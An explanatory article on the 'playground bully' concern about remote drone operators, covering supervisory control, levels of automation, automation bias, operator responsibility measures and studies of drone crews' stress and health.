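# The "playground bully" concern in supervisory control, and automation that displaces human judgement

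## What the phrase meant and the two ways to read it

In October 2005, Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge asked how to keep the operator of an armed drone from becoming the "playground bully" of the battlefield, a person who uses force too readily from a position of safety. Burridge had commanded the British forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and he raised the question in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Some drones already carried weapons by then, and their crews could sit on another continent, out of reach of anyone they attacked.

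In 2006 Robert Taylor, a British specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), borrowed the phrase for a NATO paper on supervising drones. His summary shortened it, and the shorter wording can also suggest a different fear, that automation will come to dominate its supervisor. Taylor did have that fear, but he expressed it in other words.

### Supervisory control

Both fears concern supervisory control, in which a person, the operator, sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer handles moment-to-moment control. The operator is formally answerable for what the automated system does.

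The X-45A, an experimental combat drone that Boeing built for the US military, is a simple example of supervisory control. According to Myers's *The Legal and Moral Challenges Facing the 21st Century Air Commander*, the aircraft handled routine flying automatically and followed a pre-programmed route, which a person on the ground could change by "drag and drop" on a computer screen. If a missile battery turned up ahead, a pilot flying by hand would bank the aircraft, watch the result and correct it. The X-45A's operator would move the route on the screen, and the computer would fly the turn. In demonstrations the aircraft also reacted to threats, kept formation, avoided collisions and delivered weapons, partly autonomously and partly at the direction of a ground station.

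Distance is one reason for supervisory control. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), writing for a NATO task group in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, explained that the signal between a drone and its ground station can take so long that flying by hand becomes impossible or unwise. Manpower is another reason. The task group wanted to know what it would take for one operator to control three vehicles, instead of three operators controlling one. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, observed that people increasingly had to supervise several processes at once. The operator's work then involves less steering and more judging whether the machine's plan is good.

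### Burridge's argument

Taylor's NATO paper reports the argument of the RUSI article, which begins with the person at the console. Burridge pictured a "Play Station" operator with no combat experience. Supervisory control makes such a person employable. Myers, a wing commander in the Royal Air Force (RAF), wrote that the X-45A's drag-and-drop screen removed the need for the skills and cost of highly trained aircrew. He also cited an estimate that simulator training could cut the operating and support costs of a combat drone unit to as little as a quarter of those of an F-16 squadron.

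Burridge's picture was plausible as a forecast of recruitment. Woolley (2025), in a thesis on the RAF's drone crews, records that the service often trained people from outside its aircrew branch to fly the aircraft, and later created a flying branch for them. Greg Bagwell, a retired air marshal who had overseen drone attacks in Syria, recommended what Burridge feared. According to PC Gamer's *Retired British Royal Air Force marshal calls for gamers to pilot combat*, he told a parliamentary group that the RAF should consider recruits of 18 and 19 "straight out of the PlayStation bedroom". This evidence doesn't show how such recruits behave, and people from outside the aircrew branch may have seen combat in some other role.

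Burridge's next term, the "morality of altitude", recalls an argument about manned bombers, that height protects the crew but can make the people below harder to identify. Myers gives an example from the Kosovo war, when NATO commanders had set a minimum height for flights over the Balkans to protect their aircrew. On 14 April 1999 an F-16 pilot mistook a convoy of Kosovar Albanian refugees near Djakovica for a Serbian military convoy, and the attacks that followed killed about 70 civilians and injured another 100. Myers blames the mistake directly on the height. He contrasts it with the RAF's raid on Amiens prison in February 1944, when crews released some of their bombs from as low as 10 feet to try to free more than 700 French Resistance prisoners.

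The comparison rests on a principle from the ethics of war that Myers calls "double intent". Attackers should avoid aiming at bystanders and should also accept some extra danger to spare them. A remote operator has no bodily danger to accept, and Myers doubts whether drone operations can satisfy the principle at all. But a commander who will not send a crew low over a convoy may well send a drone, because only the machine is at risk. Whether remoteness hurts or helps the people on the ground then depends on how commanders and operators use their safety.

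The third element is "emotional connectivity" with the battlefield. Draper and colleagues quote Burridge as saying that he did not expect international law to accept drones "controlled from 10 time zones away", and that he wanted "someone feeling the texture of what is going on in the battlespace". He thought robotic warfare drives a force away from that connection, which it needs to win over the local population. His case for emotional contact was therefore partly practical, and it applies even to operators who obey every rule on the use of force, because they may still misjudge a town they have never walked through.

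His expectation about the law was already hard to reconcile with practice. By the time Myers wrote, RAF personnel in a joint unit with the US Air Force were flying an armed Predator over Iraq from a base in Nevada, on orders from an air operations centre in the Middle East.

Burridge drew his question about the bully from these elements. The question contains the claim that a distant, unthreatened operator uses force too readily. This may be called the remote-bully reading. It concerns human conduct and does not depend on the computer choosing anything.

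Safety probably matters less to this argument than the image of the playground suggests. Myers notes that the crew of a B-2 stealth bomber can attack with almost no fear of conventional radar-guided defences, and that people on the ground gain nothing from the presence of two men in the cockpit. He reports that in the first 43 days of the 2003 war in Iraq, coalition fighters flew 20,228 sorties and lost one aircraft to enemy fire. If near-invulnerability were enough to produce bullies, they would have appeared among ordinary fighter pilots first. Burridge's argument is stronger when it combines safety with inexperience and emotional distance, since a fighter pilot over Iraq still had long training and some physical presence.

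A remote operator may know more or less about the situation than a pilot on board. Draper and colleagues warned that a narrow data link or poor sensor coverage can leave the operator with a "keyhole" view. They also expected that a ground crew with a good interface might in some cases understand the situation better than a pilot, because it could have more bandwidth and more sources of information. Burridge's worry is mainly that the operator feels less than a pilot would, which could be true even of an operator who knows more.

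Myers was inclined to expect the moral objection to fade. He recalled that the Second Lateran Council tried to ban the crossbow and longbow in 1139, and thought drones would also seem normal once they were common. This is a forecast about public opinion, and operators could still fire too readily even if people came to see drones as normal.

Burridge's bully is the operator at the console, as distinct from the government that sends the drone. Myers quotes Charles Dunlap, an American military lawyer, who feared that weapons expected to cause few casualties would tempt decision makers to use force more readily. A state might start more fights because its own people are safe, even if each operator behaves with great care.

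### How the short form changed the sense

In the body of Taylor's paper, the bully is clearly the human operator. Taylor presents Burridge's inexperienced, detached person at a screen and repeats the question of how to keep that person from becoming a bully. In the summary, Taylor shortens this to the risk that the "playground bully" may "become the mode of control".

The summary is worded differently from the body, but nothing suggests that the intended meaning changed. It condenses the body, where the only bully is a person. Read with the body, "the mode of control" therefore means a style of command in which operators in general come to control their drones as a bully would. However, the summary sentence doesn't mention the operator, so someone who reads it alone has to infer who or what the bully is.

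In context, the bully could easily be the machine. Engineers ordinarily use "mode" to mean the state of an automated system, such as an autopilot that holds a height or follows a route. Draper and colleagues use it this way when they insist that the user must understand "what mode the automation is in". To a reader used to that meaning, a bully that becomes the mode of control sounds like a domineering computer. On this machine-dominance reading, the automation in effect decides instead of the operator. The wording permits this reading, but neither Burridge nor Taylor put it forward as the meaning of the phrase.

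Taylor did raise the substance of this concern elsewhere in the same paper, warning that over-use of automation may reduce human authority, responsibility and competency. An operator loses authority when the machine makes the final decision, responsibility when nobody can fairly hold him to account for the result, and competency when he no longer has the skill or knowledge to judge what the machine is doing. Draper and colleagues treated these qualities, together with accountability, as the means by which armed forces keep their use of lethal force lawful.

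Taylor's more concrete worry was that an operator may approve a target based only on automatic recognition. The operator still gives the order and answers for it, but has added nothing to what the computer found.

An invented case in Myers's essay shows why that matters. Sensors are looking for a rebel leader in Uzbekistan. A computer matches an intercepted voice to him with 80 per cent certainty. An aircraft then detects a mobile device that he has used within the past two hours, and the probability that he is the one using it is again 80 per cent. Radar has found two armoured vehicles nearby, and he could be in either. Myers multiplies the three figures:

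0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32

So there is a 32 per cent chance that the leader is in the vehicle under attack, although, as Myers says, the possibility intuitively seems very strong.

Myers's calculation is open to dispute because it assumes that every detection must be correct. If the voice and the device are instead independent pieces of evidence that the leader is in the convoy, they reinforce each other. Starting from even odds, two signals worth 4 to 1 each combine to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent, and the doubt about the vehicle halves this to 47 per cent. The same sensor reports can therefore yield 32 or 47 per cent, depending on an assumption in the software. An operator who sees only a marked vehicle and a request for approval cannot tell which assumption the programmers made, or that the probability is below 50 per cent either way.

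### Levels of automation and the ways to lose control

Engineers commonly describe how much a machine decides with a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale runs from full human control to a computer that acts regardless of human input, and each position on it is called a level of automation.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the operator |
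|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a set time | May veto before the time runs out |
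| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and itself selects what to report | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without regard to the operator | Nothing |

Level 5 is called management by consent, and the machine proposes an action but carries it out only if the operator approves. Level 6 is called management by exception, and the machine acts unless the operator vetoes in time. If the operator is too distracted or overloaded to respond, the attack does not happen under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exception. The operator can make an informed veto only if there is time to check the evidence. If checking takes forty seconds and the window is thirty, the operator can only veto on a hunch.

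A single level of automation seldom describes a whole system. Draper and colleagues note that some authors use four or five levels instead of ten, and that researchers have also applied the levels separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A drone may need its operator's consent to fire but sort its sensor data with almost no human involvement. The operator then has full control over whether it fires, but very little over which vehicles appear on the screen as possible targets.

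A machine can dominate its operator openly or quietly. The open form is override, in which the machine blocks the operator's current command or acts against it. For example, a flight computer may block a steep climb that would stall the aircraft. Override is not always bad for the people concerned, since the command may have been a mistake. (Draper and colleagues use "override" for the reverse, when an operator overrules the automation and returns to manual control.)

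In the less noticeable form, crowding out, the operator keeps the formal power to decide but stops using independent judgement. An operator who approves every proposal unread is nominally working at level 5, but the machine in effect acts as it would at level 7. No alarm sounds when this begins, and the log shows a human approval for each action.

One possible cause of crowding out is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking other evidence. A person with this bias may follow the machine's advice, or assume there is no threat because it gave no warning. But automation bias is a habit of the person, and crowding out can happen without it. For example, an operator who has one minute to review twelve requests may approve them all despite thoroughly distrusting the machine.

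The remote bully and the crowded-out operator are nearly opposites, because the bully imposes too much of his own will and the operator contributes too little. A safeguard against one problem can therefore worsen the other. Software that blocks a drone from taking any shot near a school restrains a bully, but it does so by overriding the operator. Giving the operator wide discretion prevents a computer from dictating the decision, but it also gives a bully more freedom. One person can also have both faults, for instance where an interface works as what Mary Cummings, an American engineer, calls a moral buffer, which lets users distance themselves ethically from what they do through it.

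### What evidence would have to show

The central question for the remote-bully reading is whether remote operators use force more readily than crews in the air, under the same rules and against similar targets. Counting strikes will not answer it, because commanders give drones and manned aircraft different missions. If there is a difference, Burridge's argument points to two possible causes, a lack of combat experience and a lack of emotional contact. A veteran pilot who moves to a ground station should stay restrained if experience is what matters, but become less restrained if contact is. Two further questions are whether operators feel detached at all, and whether those who do make worse decisions than those who do not.

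To assess the machine-dominance reading, we need evidence about both override and crowding out. For override, we need to know how often a machine blocks a command or acts against it, whether the operator could have stopped it, and which of the two was right. For crowding out, a high approval rate proves little, since an operator who agrees with a reliable machine should approve nearly everything. Cases where the machine is wrong are more informative. We need to know how often operators catch the error and whether they would have made the same mistake without the machine's advice. It may also matter whether they are trained professionals, whether they have time to check, and whether the system needs their consent or acts unless they veto it.

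## How automation can come to dominate an operator

A machine may end up deciding in place of its operator because designers gave it the final say, because it works too fast to check, or because it controls what the operator sees. The operator may also have lost the skill to judge its proposals, may treat the computer as an authority, or may work for an employer who penalises disagreement with it. All but the first of these causes can displace the operator's judgement even when the machine has no power to override it. Several causes may be present in one control room, and a remedy for one may not address another.

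Operators can also lose control without any machine gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose it through poor sensing, bad decisions, ineffective action or too little time to react. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that the ship's display did not show how fast an aircraft was changing height, and that the controllers believed the climbing airliner was descending towards them. They lost control by Chin and colleagues' definition, but they still made the decision to fire. An accident in an automated system is therefore evidence that the machine dominated its operators only if the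 machine's output settled the decision.

### The machine has the last word

Engineers design an override by choosing a condition in which they trust the machine more than the operator. When the machine detects that condition, it blocks the operator's command or substitutes its own, and his judgement has no effect unless he can switch the function off in time. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives the example of automatic emergency braking in cars, which takes over when a crisis is developing too fast for a human to respond.

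The operator may still be responsible. Douer and Meyer describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which a person has a duty but lacks the power to carry it out. An operator whose job is to prevent attacks on civilians would be in this position if his drone selected its own targets after launch and could not be recalled.

The automation's authority is the wrong explanation if the operator had a working override, knew about it and had time to use it. It is also a misleading explanation if the machine only blocked a slip, as when a flight computer keeps a pilot from accidentally stalling the aircraft. Investigators therefore need to know what the operator was trying to do as well as what he ordered. They faced these questions after accidents involving the Patriot air-defence system and MCAS, Boeing's automatic flight-control software.

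### Proposals arrive too fast to check

Suppose that one operator supervises four drones, that each makes 15 proposals an hour, and that a proper check takes three minutes.

4 × 15 = 60 proposals an hour

60 minutes ÷ 3 minutes = 20 checks an hour

The operator can verify 20 proposals, which leaves 40 unchecked. Under management by consent, those 40 go ahead only if he approves them. If he is strict, he lets them lapse, and the drones miss any opportunities they had found. If he is under pressure to keep the drones busy, he may clear the queue by approving proposals he hasn't examined. Under management by exception, the 40 go ahead if he does nothing.

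If 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong, the unchecked 40 will contain two bad ones on average. Under consent, a strict operator avoids those two errors but gives up 38 sound proposals. Under exception, the force gets all 38 but makes both mistakes. An operator who approves proposals unread under consent gets the same result as under exception.

The figure of 20 checks is generous for management by exception, because it assumes that every veto window stays open for at least three minutes. The overload also starts with the second drone, well before the fourth, because one drone needs 45 minutes of checking an hour and two need 90. This operator therefore could not fully supervise the three drones that the NATO task group had in mind.

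A sensible operator might approve the obvious proposals in seconds and save his time for the doubtful ones, rather than give each one three minutes. If the machine's errors tend to look odd, 20 checks could catch most of them, but the danger is greatest when a wrong proposal looks like all the others.

Some experiments support the idea that hurried people check less. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) report a study in which pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they did not use all the available cues. In another study, participants redirected missiles in flight and often settled for a missile that was good enough. They could handle as many as 16 missiles before their performance fell, which shows how much the limit depends on the work each vehicle requires.

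*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), however, quotes an observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators with light loads were willing to leave most of the work to the computer, while those with heavy loads "much more often stepped in". If pace alone produced deference, the busy operators should have stepped in less. But a busy operator may overrule a computer on a hunch, without checking its work. A better test would give operators more time and change nothing else. If they still approved the same wrong proposals, pace could not be the reason.

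### The machine selects what the operator sees

A drone's sensors can collect far more data than one person can look at. Software discards most of it, ranks the rest and presents a few possible targets, perhaps with a few possible responses. The operator may study this selection carefully and still be unable to correct an omission, because he has no way of knowing about it. The selection may therefore already have determined his decision, even if he is skilled, has plenty of time and distrusts computers.

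Bainbridge pointed out that a display designed for normal conditions may hide the start of abnormal ones. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to contain. For example, an autopilot that corrects for a growing imbalance keeps the aircraft level, so the crew has little reason to look for a problem.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a machine limits an operator's options. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the results of 274, who each watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In every video the drone got into difficulty, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six responses or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the responses available and greyed out the others as unsafe. In the first nine videos, the correct response was available.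 In the tenth, every response led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

People with one response felt less responsible than everyone else and made faster, more accurate decisions. Narrowing the choice from six responses to four or two did not significantly change how responsible people felt or how accurate they were. Participants with one response could still refuse it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Refusing would not have solved the drone's problem, and Faas and colleagues regard that kind of option as a pseudo-choice.

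The result is reassuring about modest filtering, at least when the filter keeps the correct response. It doesn't show what happens when the software removes the correct response and leaves two bad ones. An operator in that position might feel just as responsible as the participants with two responses did, even though neither choice would help, so feeling responsible is weak evidence that a person had real control.

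Researchers could test whether a particular system's selection of information affects decisions by giving some operators an independent source, such as the unfiltered video or a report from someone on the ground. If those operators decided differently from the ones who relied on the filtered display, the second group had less control than their power of approval suggested.

### The operator loses the skill to disagree

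Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial plants, argued that automation takes away the practice people need for when it fails. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, but an inexperienced one overshoots, and the output swings around the target. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when he takes over. By then something has already gone wrong, and the work is harder than usual.

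Judgement also depends on practice. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they most easily recall knowledge they use often. They also need to keep track of its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who turns to the problem only when an alarm sounds has to act on much less information.

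She was particularly concerned about the next generation of operators. The first people to supervise automated plants had often run them by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills", which their successors would never have acquired. Burridge's "Play Station" operator would be one of these successors. Burridge feared that inexperience would make him a bully, and it could also leave him unable to tell when the computer was wrong.

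Watching for errors is difficult even for a skilled person. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happened on it. Employers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection was that employers give the operator "an impossible task". They install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, and then ask a person to check it. The operator cannot repeat the computer's calculations in time, so he can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the original task, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it as a check.

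That conclusion holds when checking an answer takes as much work as finding it, but often checking is easier. An operator who could never have searched ten thousand images for a missile launcher may see at once that the vehicle the computer marked is a bus. He still needs to know what a launcher looks like from above, but he doesn't need to match the computer's speed.

Some experimental evidence supports the loss of skill. Chen and colleagues describe a fault-diagnosis study in which participants who had worked with the highest level of automation did worse when they returned to manual work. Bainbridge's argument would be much weaker as an explanation of crowding out if operators with regular manual practice were no better at catching a machine's errors than operators without it.

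Bainbridge also knew of people who resisted automation. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She connected this with the value people place on their skill, which gives them status and the confidence that they can take over. Workers who have never had the skill have less reason to switch to manual.

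### The computer becomes an authority

An operator may also let a computer decide because he thinks it has the right to. Mary Cummings included this in her concept of a moral buffer, which can be an automated recommendation as well as an interface. She used the term in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004), which dealt with highly autonomous weapons, and extended the argument to medicine and other fields in her 2006 essay.

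Distance makes it easier for people to detach themselves from what they do. Cummings cites Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who argued that people resist killing less as they get further from the victim, and that screens and sights also create emotional distance. She also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent did when the victim was out of sight and out of contact.

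The computer's apparent authority adds to the effect. Pilots ask "What is it doing?" about their automated systems, as though speaking of another crew member. Interviews with 29 computer science students suggested that even people who know computers well hold them partly responsible for errors. If the computer seems to be an agent with a legitimate role, operators can feel that they only followed its recommendation. Cummings thought small design features might encourage this detachment, and she objected to a military planning tool that offered help through a cheerful cartoon dog.

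Cummings's medical example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it when considering whether to withdraw life support. She feared that its consistent accuracy would lead overworked staff to rely on it more and more, until its advice became a rule of thumb and then the default. A doctor could then say that the computer had made the decision. She presented this as a possibility and gave no evidence that hospitals had reached this point.

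The moral buffer connects the two readings of Burridge's phrase, since the same screen can make killing feel distant and make the computer seem to be in charge. An operator who is too ready to use force and one who simply obeys the computer will both approve an attack it recommends, so records of approved attacks alone can't distinguish them. But when the computer advises against an attack, the obedient operator holds fire, while the bully looks for a way to fire anyway.

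Faas and colleagues' experiment partly supports Cummings. The participants with one option, who felt less responsible, also felt that they knew less and had less influence over the crash. Ratings of the computer's responsibility differed only between the groups with one and six options, and ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change, so these participants seem to have given up some responsibility without clearly assigning it elsewhere. They also made better decisions than the others, so feeling less responsible did not make them careless in this task, where the one option offered was nearly always right.

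According to *Conscientious Centaurs*, there is little research on how autonomous weapons affect their users, and some writers expect less trauma while others expect users to become desensitised. The moral buffer would be a much weaker explanation if operators who felt detached were just as likely as others to question a wrong recommendation, or if people treated the same advice identically whether they thought it came from a computer or a junior colleague.

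### Disagreement costs more than agreement

Organisations can make operators defer to a computer even when they have no particular respect for it. An operator who rejects a recommendation may have to write a report, justify the decision to a superior or take the blame if it is wrong. If he accepts a recommendation that proves wrong, he can blame the machine.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models the pressure to follow a recommendation mathematically. In the main version of the model, a person incurs an extra penalty for errors made after departing from a recommendation. In a simpler version, any departure incurs a penalty, whether or not it leads to an error.

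A small example shows how the simpler version works. Suppose that attacking a wrong target and missing a genuine one are equally bad, at 10 points each. An operator who cares only about these errors will approve an attack when he thinks the target is more likely than not to be genuine. Now suppose that refusing the computer's recommendation to attack costs him another 4 points in paperwork and awkward questions. If he thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that the target is genuine, his expected costs are:

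Refuse: 0.35 × 10 + 4 = 7.5

Approve: 0.65 × 10 = 6.5

He approves the attack although he believes it is probably a mistake. The extra 4-point penalty for refusing has lowered his threshold for approval from a 50 to a 30 per cent chance that the attack is right. If the penalty applies only when a refusal turns out to be an error, the threshold falls less, to about 42 per cent.

The same pressure can restrain the operator. If the computer advises holding fire and he loses 4 points for departing from its advice, he will not attack until he is 70 per cent sure of the target. A rule that penalises disagreement pushes him toward whatever the computer recommends, so it may control a bully whenever the software is cautious.

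Making people answer for their decisions can reduce their deference to automation. Cummings cites an experiment in which people who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation made fewer errors of automation bias. It also matters which decisions require a justification. Approval is the easy course when only refusals require one, but an operator who must also be ready to explain his approvals has a reason to examine them.

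If operators approved just as many wrong recommendations when they faced no penalty for refusing, institutional pressure could not explain the crowding out of their judgement. Measuring how heavily real employers penalise disagreement is a separate task that requires workplace records.

### Measuring the operator's influence

Douer and Meyer proposed a way to put a number on the human share of a decision. They measure uncertainty with entropy, a quantity from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event whose outcome is certain has an entropy of zero. Their measure is:

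human responsibility = uncertainty left in the outcome once the machine's part is known ÷ total uncertainty in the outcome

In their notation, with Z for the action that the system carries out:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | all machine variables) ÷ H(Z)

The machine variables include what the machine sensed, how it analysed the information and what action it selected. The score is 0 if these variables fully predict the outcome, because no uncertainty remains for the human to account for, and 1 if they don't help predict it at all. Douer and Meyer use the score to measure causal responsibility, meaning the person's unique contribution to the outcome, and not moral or legal responsibility.

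For a machine that gives a single yes-or-no recommendation, Y, and an operator whose choice, X, the system always carries out, the measure becomes H(X | Y) ÷ H(X). Suppose that the machine recommends "engage" half the time and the operator departs from its advice equally often either way. The total uncertainty is then one bit. If he departs in 5 per cent of cases, the score is:

−(0.05 × log₂ 0.05) − (0.95 × log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.29

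At 1 per cent it falls to about 0.08. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1.0, the highest possible value.

The coin-tosser shows that influence is not the same as quality. If the machine is right in 95 per cent of cases, with its errors equally common in both directions, several kinds of operator compare as follows:

| What the operator does | Responsibility score | Correct decisions |
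|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 | 95% |
| Departs from it in a random 5% of cases | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| Departs from it exactly when it is wrong | 0.29 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 1.0 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 5% |

The ideal supervisor and one who interferes at random get the same score. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine advises scores 0, because the advice still predicts his choice perfectly. A person with flawless judgement who never looked at the advice would score 0.29, because he would still agree with it in 95 per cent of cases. A low score therefore does not prove that the machine caused the operator's choices. To test that, researchers would have to change the advice and see whether his choices changed.

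Douer and Meyer applied the measure to an imaginary weapon system in which the operator had some information of his own and used it rationally. His share fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as good as he was at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the machine was three times as good. Giving him the final decision did not prevent this, because a rational person relies heavily on a much better source.

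Management by consent and management by exception were equivalent in the analysis, because the operator chooses whether to engage in both cases and the model has no time limit. The example of the four drones shows how much the model misses by leaving out time limits. The model also assumes the system's behaviour is stable over time, which does not fit an operator who is gradually losing skill.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments in which participants classified items with the help of an automated system. The model's predicted scores correlated strongly with participants' actual contributions and with their own ratings of those contributions, except that participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a system that was much better than they were.

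*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines responsibility very differently. A person is responsible for an outcome if they had an action available that would have prevented it, whatever anyone else did. An operator with a reliable veto meets this condition for every attack, including the 40 he had no time to examine, because he could have refused them all. This definition identifies operators who lack the power to stop a machine, but not those who have the power and lack the time, knowledge or freedom to use it well. Douer and Meyer's measure can show that such operators have little effect on the results.

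### When following the machine is justified

If a machine makes better decisions than its operator, perhaps the operator should follow it. On this view, an operator with little influence is doing the job properly, and calling this domination is a mistake.

The arithmetic strongly supports this objection. Suppose a machine is right 95 per cent of the time, the operator alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the machine will be right in 19 of those. So even when the operator is convinced the machine is wrong, it is usually the better guide. If the operator always overrides the machine, accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent.

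The operator can still be useful if he knows when to insist. In 4 of every 100 cases, he is right and the machine is wrong. If he overrules it in 3 of those, and also in 2 of the 19 cases where it is right and he is wrong, accuracy rises to 96 per cent. To do this he needs more than a general feeling of disagreement. He might know a fact that the machine lacks, for example if he has heard over the radio that a school has moved into the building on the screen.

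The argument for deference also assumes that the machine is designed to weigh errors as the operator would. Douer and Meyer examined what happens when it is not, for example when the operator regards harm to civilians as far worse than the designers did. Even with a machine three times as good at recognising targets, a sufficiently large difference in values raised the rational operator's share from below 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. The machine may classify vehicles very well and still recommend attacks that the operator has good reason to refuse.

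To justify deference, the system's accuracy must also hold in the conditions where the operator is working. Accuracy of 95 per cent in open desert tests is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a crowded town. An operator who defers for good reasons knows where the figure came from and becomes more cautious when the setting changes, while one whose judgement has been displaced keeps approving the system's recommendations.

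If deference is right in every case, the operator contributes nothing to the decisions. Douer and Meyer thought designers would then have to choose between removing the person and limiting the automation. They warned against the compromise of keeping someone at the console to satisfy a rule, because that person may take the blame for errors he had almost no chance of preventing.

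## Surveys, health records and interviews with drone crews

Researchers have mostly studied whether distance makes operators act like bullies indirectly, by asking whether drone crews suffer over what they do. Many crew members do, so distance doesn't make operators callous in general. But their suffering doesn't rule out that they were too quick to kill, because a person can act too quickly and still regret it.

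### How distance could remove restraint

The psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement may explain how a decent recruit could become Burridge's bully. Most people hold back from cruelty partly because they would condemn themselves for it. Bandura argued that people can switch off this self-censure by using euphemisms for the harm or by ceasing to see the victim as fully human, and can then do things that would otherwise have appalled them.

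*The Distance Paradox*, Peter Lee's study of RAF drone crews, quotes Bandura's examples of slang from the American drone community, including "touchdowns" and "jackpots". *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Jevglevskaja and Galliott, finds similar language in a first-hand account of a missile strike on an armed truck, in which the narrator calls the dead driver a bonus: "Two for the price of one."

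Remote work could make such disengagement easier. Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* describes a "video-game problem" that several critics of drones have raised. On this view, an operator who sees human-shaped silhouettes on a screen forgets how serious killing is, and so kills too easily and too often. Royakkers and van Est, two of the critics he cites, feared that "cubicle warriors" would do things they would never do on the battlefield.

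Health surveys can't easily refute this theory. A morally disengaged operator would sleep well and tell a researcher that he felt fine. Bandura would therefore predict low rates of distress, but we would also expect them among well-prepared crews who attack only legitimate targets. Lee objects that Bandura seems to treat all killing as harmful conduct, including attacks on combatants that may save other lives. An operator who feels little remorse after a justified attack is not necessarily morally disengaged.

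Being out of danger could also make operators more careful. Enemark cites Marcus Schulzke's argument that soldiers on the ground may attack imagined threats, while a drone operator never needs to fire in self-defence and can therefore work under stricter rules. Both sides start from the operator's safety, so choosing between them requires evidence about real crews.

### Stress and illness in the US Air Force

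In the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* (2013), Jean Otto and Bryant Webber describe a voluntary survey by Chappelle and colleagues at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine. Of the 600 people who operated armed Predators and Reapers, 15.3 per cent described themselves as highly stressed and 19.5 per cent had high levels of emotional exhaustion. Both figures were higher among the 264 who worked on the unarmed Global Hawk, at 19.4 and 33.0 per cent.

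The armed crews were not worse off, which suggests that killing was not the main source of strain. Otto and Webber mention more ordinary pressures, such as shift work, remote bases and no clear boundary between combat and family life. Exhaustion among crews is therefore poor evidence that they feel guilt about killing.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is more closely connected with violence. People with it relive a threatening event, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge. Enemark reports that in a later survey of 1,084 drone operators by Chappelle's group, 4.3 per cent had symptoms of PTSD, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of military personnel returning from deployment. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a review by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues of research up to September 2023, gives a wider range of 4 to 18 per cent for troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan,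 so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

Drone crews would probably have a lower rate of PTSD than the returning troops even if they felt the same about the people they killed, because many of the troops had feared for their own lives, which is itself a cause of PTSD. Even a large gap would therefore not show that drone crews cared less about killing.

Otto and Webber made a closer comparison using pilots' medical records. From October 2003 to the end of 2011, they followed 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. They counted diagnoses such as depression, anxiety and PTSD, as well as counselling for problems such as troubled relationships. Drone pilots had 25.0 new cases per 1,000 person-years (1,000 people observed for a year each, or the equivalent), compared with 15.9 for the other pilots.

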